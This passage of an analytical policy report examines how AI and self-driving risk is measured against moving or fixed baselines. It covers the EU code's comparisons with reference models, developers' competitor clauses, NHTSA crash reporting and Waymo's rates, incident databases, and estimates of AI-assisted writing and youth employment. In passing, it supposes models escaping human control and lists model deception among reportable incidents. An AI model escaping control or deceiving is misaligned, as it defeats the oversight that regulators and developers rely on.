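Models released before July 2025 can therefore serve as references even if they never went through the assessment, much as American device makers can trace a chain of predicates back to products sold before 1976. A company automatically counts as knowing enough about its own models to use them as references. It can also use another developer's model if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights, but it will rarely have that for a rival's closed model.

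A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" on three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is.

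The chapter gives no figure for a "minor" or "material" increase, but companies must include a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The table shows how the status changes a company's duties.

| Duty | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give external evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
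| Update the Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Decide whether the model's risks are acceptable | Still required |
| Explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions | Required because of the comparison |

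### Whether comparisons can form a chain

The chapter does not directly address whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one. A model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The answer therefore depends on whether a model that skipped external evaluation counts as having completed that process.

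On a permissive reading, a company that uses the exemption from external evaluation has still completed the full assessment, because the exemption is part of the rules for that assessment. The company has also judged the risks acceptable and sent in a Model Report.

On a strict reading, a similarly safe model has not completed the full process. If its reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process, which implies that the full process was not completed before. Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The strict reading is therefore stronger, but a company could still argue that a similarly safe model has completed the process.

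Other clauses would limit a chain even on the permissive reading. Companies must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and state what safeguards each tier requires. These tiers work as fixed references because whether a model reaches one doesn't depend on how the previous model scored. But each company writes its own tiers and can revise them if it records how and why.

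### Four models with small increases

Suppose model A has completed the full assessment, including external evaluation, and scores 40 on a benchmark of cyberattack skills. Models B, C and D each score 2 points higher than the one before. The company treats an increase of up to 3 points as minor, and the models meet all the other conditions.

| Model | Score | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
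|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | External evaluation | External evaluation |
| B | 42 | Exempt (2 points above A) | Exempt (2 points above A) |
| C | 44 | Exempt (2 points above B) | External evaluation (4 points above A) |
| D | 46 | Exempt (2 points above C) | Exempt (2 points above C) |

On the permissive reading, D is 6 points above the last model that outsiders tested, twice the increase the company would accept in a single comparison. The permissive reading is the same last-approved rule that let medical software decline in a simulation. On the strict reading, no exempt model can be more than 3 points above a fully assessed one. The reference still rises from 40 to 44, but only after external evaluators have tested C and the company has found C's risks acceptable.

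If the company's next risk tier began at 45 points, D would reach it on either reading. The company would then struggle to call the increase immaterial, so D should lose its exemption. So a chain can run furthest when the tiers are far apart.

The readings also differ if new evidence shows that A's risks were never acceptable. A then loses its status, and the company has six months to deal with B. On the permissive reading, the company would have to reconsider C only if B also lost its status, and D only if C did.

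A quick benchmark might not detect these steps. On a 200-question test, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so when the measured increase is 2 points, the true change could easily be zero or 6. To apply the required safety margin properly, the company would need a much larger test before claiming the exemption.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

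AI developers also use comparisons in their own safety policies, where the usual term is marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total amount. The baseline could be what people can do without AI, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

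*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides these baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only technology from 2023, and works as a fixed reference. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one.

The choice can reverse the apparent trend. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how much a model helps people cause harm with a ratio:

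uplift = performance with AI / performance with conventional tools

Because researchers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, they would use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Suppose 5% of novices complete such a task with conventional tools, and three successive models raise that share.

| Tools available | Novices who succeed | Uplift over conventional tools | Uplift over the previous best tool |
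|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools | 5% | n/a | n/a |
| First model | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second model | 14% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Third model | 18% | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The danger from models keeps growing relative to conventional tools, and more than three times as many novices now succeed as with those tools. Each new model still seems to add less danger than the last when it is compared with the previous best tool.

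Trials with people can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of minor new versions from their benchmark scores. They would fit a formula to trials of older models and run a new trial if the forecast passed a set level. Like the EU's comparison, this saves work, but every forecast is still relative to people without AI, so a series of small increases cannot reset the baseline. The forecast could be wrong if a new version has a dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't cover.

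### Why developers compare their models with what is available

A safeguard achieves little if the same help is freely available elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a company whose model refuses certain biology questions may frustrate honest researchers and barely slow an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025).

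Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but an experiment can show whether people do better with a model than without it.

Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle prevents companies from lowering the standard, whereas a comparison with a careless competitor can allow them to lower it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had caused more deaths.

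### Why small increases can add up

Before lowering its safeguards, a company would need to know that a rival's model is equally dangerous and less protected. Companies often keep such details confidential, and they struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models.

Total risk could still rise even if the company were right about the rival. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to switch to, or may do more damage by using both models together. The number of victims of accidents, such as harmful health advice, grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. And if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model.

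One developer adds less to the total risk when the others are already dangerous, so the excuse that a single company makes little difference is strongest when disaster is already almost certain. A participant in the forum discussion *Marginal risk is BS* argued that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. Another gave the counterexample of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. The total risk is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. If the risks were 1% each, removing one would cut the total by about a third.

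For slow-moving harms, the most serious objection to these rules is that companies can use each release to justify the next. If every company accepts a small increase in risk over the best available model, each decision looks reasonable, but the danger from available models keeps growing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can encourage "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks". The Frontier Model Forum has itself raised the possibility of "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues.

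A pre-AI baseline shows this growth, but not whether one company's safeguard still helps. Companies could use a post-AI baseline to decide which safeguards are useful and a pre-AI baseline to report how much danger has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and recommends that they state it clearly.

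### Competitor clauses in developers' frameworks

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to competitors' models. Under Meta's, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither would reach the threshold.

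The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the other developer's safeguards, so if that developer weakens them further, OpenAI's minimum falls too. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase.

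On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the EU code. The middle of its three tiers for chemical and biological weapons measures against a fixed date. A model reaches that tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but gives no date. A model that adds little to today's search engines but a lot to those of 2021 would fit both tiers. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, so the fixed date and the competitor clause coexist.

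Anthropic has changed its position more. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By May 2025 the company was saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

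Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which gives them a fixed minimum.

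Anthropic also uses fixed reference points for some dangers. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of the situation without the model is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For AI that speeds up AI research, one warning sign is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. If Anthropic instead compared each year's progress with the previous year's, a steady acceleration of 30% a year would never count as a doubling, even though the rate would more than double in three years.

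Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust its security recommendations if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also describes some safeguards as much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote contain no fixed date. These researchers also report that the company removed a February 2025 statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

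### How the AI Office handles these comparisons

The EU code allows one direct comparison with competitors. A model is exempt from the chapter's security duties, which protect its weights from theft, if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. However, the baseline rises whenever a company releases an open model more capable than all earlier ones. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether companies may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

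The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is supposed to make companies apply the code consistently. The European Commission's public page on the code mentions this taskforce but contains no ruling on chains of reference models, the size of a minor increase or comparisons with competitors. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply.

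Outsiders cannot easily infer the AI Office's interpretation from what companies do. Companies explain their comparisons in Model Reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish even a summary for a similarly safe model. A chain of exempt models could therefore form without any public record.

The AI Office could detect one by comparing each new model with the last model that external evaluators tested. Companies have to keep their detailed evaluation results for at least ten years after a model's release and provide them on request. But they must also use state-of-the-art benchmarks, so the tests will change as the field advances, and the comparison will then require running the new tests on a working copy of the older model.

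## Crash reports, incident databases and changing reporting rules

Regulators rely mostly on reports to track harm that has already happened, because they cannot rerun last year's traffic the way they can rerun a test on an old model. The number of reports depends on who has to file them and which events count. In the United States, the only national record of self-driving crashes comes from an order whose reporting criteria have changed twice since 2021.

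### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 system, found in many new cars, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

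| In force from | Serious crashes, both kinds of system | Other crashes, automated driving systems only |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Within one day: death, hospital treatment, tow-away, airbag deployment, or any involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Monthly: any property damage or injury |
| May 2023 | Same crashes, but within five days if there was only a tow-away or airbag deployment | No change |
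| June 2025 | Within five days: as before, but a vulnerable road user must have been hit, and tow-aways no longer count for Level 2 | Monthly: damage above $1,000, or less if no other vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle hit something |

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (August 2021) only moved reporting to a new website. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) changed the deadlines and clarified that a system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and failed. The clarification could add a few crashes that companies had previously left out.

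The largest changes came with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Under the old rules, if a pedestrian stepped into the road and a car with a Level 2 system swerved into a parked van, the company had to report the crash because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. Now the company has to report it only if someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag deploys. Consumer Reports criticised the end of tow-away reports for Level 2 cars and argued that the government should be strengthening the programme.

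### Comparing crash rates across the 2025 change

For driverless cars, the new rules mainly drop the requirement to report minor collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated one. An operator doesn't have to report a crash in which a driver bumps its stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, but must still report one in which the robotaxi bumps the other car. Waymo (2025) notes that no set of human crash data has this asymmetry, and the company has stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers.

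Imagine a company that files 100 reports over 10 million miles before the change and 150 over 30 million miles after it. Its rate appears to halve, from 10 reports per million miles to 5. But suppose the new threshold excludes 40% of the crashes that once counted. The 150 reports are then only 60% of the old total, so the like-for-like figure is

150 / 0.6 = 250 crashes, or 250 / 30 = 8.3 per million miles.

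The rate has really fallen by 17%. The result depends heavily on the excluded share.

| Share of crashes the new threshold excludes | Like-for-like rate per million miles | Change from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | −50% |
| 20% | 6.3 | −38% |
| 40% | 8.3 | −17% |
| 50% | 10.0 | None |
| 60% | 12.5 | +25% |

An analyst can estimate the share by applying the new threshold to the old reports, because the old rules covered more crashes. If 60 of the original 100 would still count, the rate under the new rules fell from 6 to 5 per million miles, again a drop of 17%. This bridge test can't apply the old threshold to the new reports, because companies stopped reporting minor crashes.

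The number of reports can also fall because the reporting rules change. Before June 2025, a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator might both report the same crash, but now only one of them generally has to. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that duplicates remain and provides an identifier for matching reports of the same incident. The agency keeps the data from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files, which makes the break in the series clear.

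Serious crashes are easier to compare over time. Airbag deployments in driverless cars, for example, have been reportable throughout. Waymo expects its injury counts to be unaffected too, but the order's wording leaves a small gap. If another car hits a robotaxi, causes less than $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no hospital visit, none of the reporting criteria clearly applies. The gap may rarely matter, because even a light impact can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. But front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, so the gap is worth checking.

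### Crashes without miles

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so a rise in crashes may only mean more driving. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A manufacturer that improves its cars' data connection will report more crashes even if the cars are as safe as before.

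### How Waymo calculates the human crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Waymo's online safety data. The company had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for humans:

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates. It counts passenger vehicles in crashes that injured anyone, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove on similar roads. A collision between two human drivers counts twice because the mileage total includes both vehicles' miles.

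NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. It then weights the rate by where its own cars drive:

human rate = sum over all areas of (area's share of Waymo's miles × human rate in that area).

This adjustment matters because human crash rates vary greatly between cities.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate |
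|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

If Waymo drove half its miles in Phoenix and half in San Francisco, the human rate would be 4.33. If it drove three-quarters of its miles in San Francisco, the human rate would rise to 5.52 without any change in how anyone drove. Hospitals adjust for case mix in the same way.

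### What stays fixed and what moves

The underlying human crash data are a fixed reference. Waymo's download files up to September 2025 are labelled "2022benchmark", and the company still uses the same published human rates, extended to new cities. But the weights change whenever Waymo's driving changes, and Waymo has also changed its method. In October 2024 it introduced the current location adjustment and began reading crash descriptions to find injuries that the standard form had missed. It added Austin in March 2025.

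The combined human rate has therefore risen to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, from 2.80 in an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues of 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023. Waymo's rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67. Because both rates rose, the gap between them shrank only slightly, with Waymo's rate going from 85% below the human rate to 82% below it. Waymo's current rate is 76% below the old human rate.

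That does not show that Waymo's cars have become less safe. A rate of 0.41 over 7.1 million miles represents three crashes, so control limits around it would be very wide, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 1.2. The newer method also finds more injuries, and Waymo may now drive on harder streets. To learn whether its safety has changed, an analyst would have to recalculate the rates for both periods with the current method. Waymo makes this easier by keeping old versions of its data online and publishing notes on each change.

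The headline figure also combines every driverless mile since the service began, across many versions of the software, so recent changes have little effect on it. If Waymo's cars drove another 50 million miles with only 60% fewer injury crashes than humans, their injury crash rate relative to the human rate would have more than doubled, but the combined figure would only fall from 82% to 79%.

Analysts can avoid this by subtracting one release from the next. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes in its update at 170 million miles. If the human rate was about the same before and after that update, the next 101 million miles must have had roughly 81% to 83% fewer injury crashes. I see no sign of a large recent decline in safety, although a bad month could still be hidden in that total.

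Comparing Waymo with human drivers is unlikely to reveal a slow decline in its safety, because the human crash rate is so much higher. Waymo's rate could double to 1.34 and still be 64% below the human rate. The same problem arises when much-improved medical software is compared with its first version. A regulator who wants early warning should also compare Waymo with its own past performance in the same areas.

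### What outside researchers found

IIHS analysed crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22% of these. Under the old rules, a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own estimate. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

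Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's lower figure may only reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes are reported to the police. Waymo has similarly argued that California police records miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, so under-reporting can explain the difference only if it is worse in San Francisco.

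The IIHS method could still be used after the 2025 change, because most crashes that a person would report to the police cause an injury or more than $1,000 of damage. However, the researchers had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep those descriptions confidential. IIHS wants standard national reporting of crashes and mileage, and its president said the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

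Outsiders have raised several objections to the comparison itself:

- **Empty cars.** Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes with an airbag deployment, which don't depend on passengers, are also down 82%. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the difference.
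- **Freeways.** Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The results therefore apply to surface streets.
- **A low bar.** Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is too weak a standard. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive ones. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

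Waymo acknowledges that the 32% correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Removing it would lower the human rate to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage to 74%, which is still large.

### How AI incident databases find their entries

Most other AI harms have no equivalent of a crash-reporting order, so researchers often count news stories. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs, opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm involving AI, usually a news article. Editors decide whether each report qualifies and group reports of the same event into one incident.

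The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The software searches news from around the world for articles about AI harms and groups those that describe the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. This method covers far more news than a small team of editors could, but a software update could suddenly change the count. A bridge test, which runs the old and new versions on the same archive of articles, would show how much of a jump came from the update.

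The OECD's monthly incident total rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Stanford University's annual AI Index used the AI Incident Database to count 123 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

Those totals can change after publication. The edition with the 2024 figure gave the increase over 2023 as 56%, which implies about 149 incidents for 2023 rather than the 123 first reported. Editors had evidently added older incidents after the first count. Comparing the first count for each year gives an increase of 89%. The 56% figure probably understates how fast entries were increasing, because the 2023 count had an extra year to grow while the 2024 count was new.

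### Why a count can fall while harm rises

The number of entries depends on four things:

entries = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share that the press covers × share that the database adds.

Entries in an incident database can double because more dangerous AI or heavier use harmed more people, or because journalists took more interest or editors worked through a backlog.

Press interest can also fade. In 2023 a lawyer in New York made international news by citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with many hundreds of similar filings, and most receive little attention. If journalists and editors come to see a type of harm as ordinary, their baseline has shifted. The following example assumes that the database adds every event the press covers.

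| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI (billions) | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful events per billion uses | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Share that the press covers | 10% | 4% |
| Database entries | 100 | 96 |

Harm has more than doubled, but the number of entries has fallen by 4%. Dividing the entries by AI use would be more misleading, because the apparent rate would fall by half while the true rate rose by a fifth.

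Researchers can check for fatigue with records that do not depend on what journalists find interesting. They could search court decisions for invented citations, and insurance claims or hospital records for physical injuries. Comparing the two databases would help less, because both rely on news reports and would miss the same unreported events.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

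Laws can reduce the dependence on news by requiring companies to report incidents themselves. In late 2026, such requirements applied to developers of the most advanced models in the EU and California, but New York's had not yet taken effect.

| | Status in late 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure failures and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
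| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours |

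The EU has a wider reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but it has postponed the rules for those systems until at least December 2027. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes with any amount of damage, so its records began seven years before the federal ones.

The legal definitions give regulators a starting point for comparisons over time, but not yet a usable trend. Europe's series is little more than a year old, and companies must still judge what makes harm "serious" and whether a model indirectly caused it. If a large fine made them more cautious, reports could rise without any additional harm. California requires state officials to review some of its definitions every year and recommend updates. Those updates would keep the law relevant but could make reports from different years harder to compare.

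The set of companies a reporting rule covers can change even if its definitions don't. California's law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed that threshold, and the number of reports may grow. Regulators could separate this effect from other changes by also publishing a count for the companies covered from the start.

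None of these incident rules requires companies to report how much people use their models, so regulators cannot calculate incident rates from the reports alone. California also counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly worse at their jobs would not meet this threshold, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

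## Writing, jobs and clinical skill measured from before generative AI

Researchers look for harms spread thinly over many people in statistics on whole groups instead of incident reports. Some use the period before AI became common as a fixed reference. For writing and jobs, that period usually ends with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For colonoscopy, it ends when clinics install software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors can come to rely on this software in much the same way as people rely on generative AI, although the software itself is not generative.

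### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "crucial", far more often than scientists used to. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used these words to estimate how many abstracts had been written or edited with AI. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. Then, borrowing the idea of excess deaths, they compared each word's share in 2024 with the share they would have expected without AI:

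expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share instead, which keeps the estimate of AI use cautious. They left out 2023 because AI could already have affected word use that year.

In 2024 the word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If AI caused the whole excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with an AI tool. The true share is probably higher, since many AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The excess was 13.4 points for a list of ten common words and 13.6 points for a separate list of 291 rarer words, so they put the minimum share at 13.5%.

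Fashions in scientific writing rarely change this fast. From 2013 to 2019, no single word exceeded its expected share by more than 1 point. Even the pandemic produced a smaller jump. In 2021, a list of four words such as "covid" exceeded its expected share by 6.9 points. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) checks the method by applying it to 2022, when almost no author could have used ChatGPT, so any excess in that year is a false alarm.

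A minimum estimate for one year can also change as more data arrive. In an early version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) reported at least 10% for 2024, using abstracts only up to June. The figure rose when they added the rest of the year.

### From a minimum to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate the actual share. Let β be the share of papers written with some help from AI, h the share of human-written papers that contain a word from the list, and a the same share among AI-assisted papers. The share observed in all papers is then

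q = (1 − β)h + βa, which gives β = (q − h) / (a − h).

Nobody can observe a directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the formula gives a minimum of 17 / 67 = 25%, because a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and the simple excess does not count them. If the word list is so long that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, a is close to 1, and Holzwarth and colleagues treat the minimum as an estimate.

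They applied this to open-access biomedical papers, with expected shares based on the trend from 2018 to 2022.

| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

By the new method, AI use in abstracts rose by about 70% from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the earlier estimate for 2024 (13.5%) with the new one for 2025 (53%) would give an almost fourfold rise. Most of that apparent jump is a series break, caused by the new formula and a different set of papers.

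A full paper counts as AI-assisted if any part of it shows signs of AI, so the 89% includes papers in which AI polished only a few paragraphs. In random passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The method also cannot distinguish using a chatbot for help with English grammar from having it write the argument. In 2025 the estimate was 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for countries where most are. Kobak and colleagues suggest that some of that gap may exist because native speakers are better at noticing and deleting typical chatbot words.

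Other methods have given very different estimates. Two studies estimated AI use in computer-science abstracts from early 2024 by comparing them with sample texts written by chatbots. One estimate was 18% and the other was 35%, because the result depends on the models and prompts chosen. Surveys support the higher estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

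### Why the word method weakens

The estimates depend on what would have happened to the words without AI, which nobody can observe. The figures for American papers show how much this matters. In 2022, 93% of them contained at least one word from the list, and in 2025, 97% did. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 93%, AI use in 2025 was about

(97 − 93) / (100 − 93) = 57%.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 39%, which implies an expected share of about 95%, because the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The published percentages are rounded, so the 57% could be off by 10 points either way, but the choice between a flat level and a rising trend clearly affects the result. Their simulation estimated the true level of AI use to within 2 points, but it treated the human word shares as known, so it did not test the projection.

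The word lists also go out of date. Some scientists now avoid words that make them look like chatbot users, and newer models may use different ones. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts containing various words in journals published by MDPI. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula of Kobak and colleagues to these figures, with the trend extended by a year for 2025.

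| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Excess in 2024 (points) | Excess in 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 3.3% | 3.5% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| pivotal | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| enhance | 3.1% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| robust | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 1.3 | 3.4 |

An analyst who tracked only "crucial" would report at least 6.0% AI use in 2024 and at least 3.8% in 2025. Both minimums can be correct even if AI use did not fall. Tracking many words gives some protection, since other words can replace those that fade. But Holzwarth and colleagues chose words that stood out in 2024, so they could miss ones that became popular later.

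People can also pick up chatbot vocabulary and use it in their own writing, which would raise the estimate even if the number of scientists using AI stayed the same. Some evidence suggests that people already do this in speech. Holzwarth and colleagues believe such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing, but acknowledge that extending the old trend becomes "more tenuous" with time.

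The type of text has to stay the same too. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found its rarest group of marker words in only 7% as many abstracts as full papers. A list of marker words that works well on full papers may therefore match very few abstracts.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have used a similar starting point to look for effects on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much AI could do or change the work. Since generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to that of other workers, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms.

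Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the paper in August with data up to June 2026. They found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 13% and 19% figures are described differently, so the 6-point difference may not exactly measure one year's change, but the researchers report that the gap has widened steadily.

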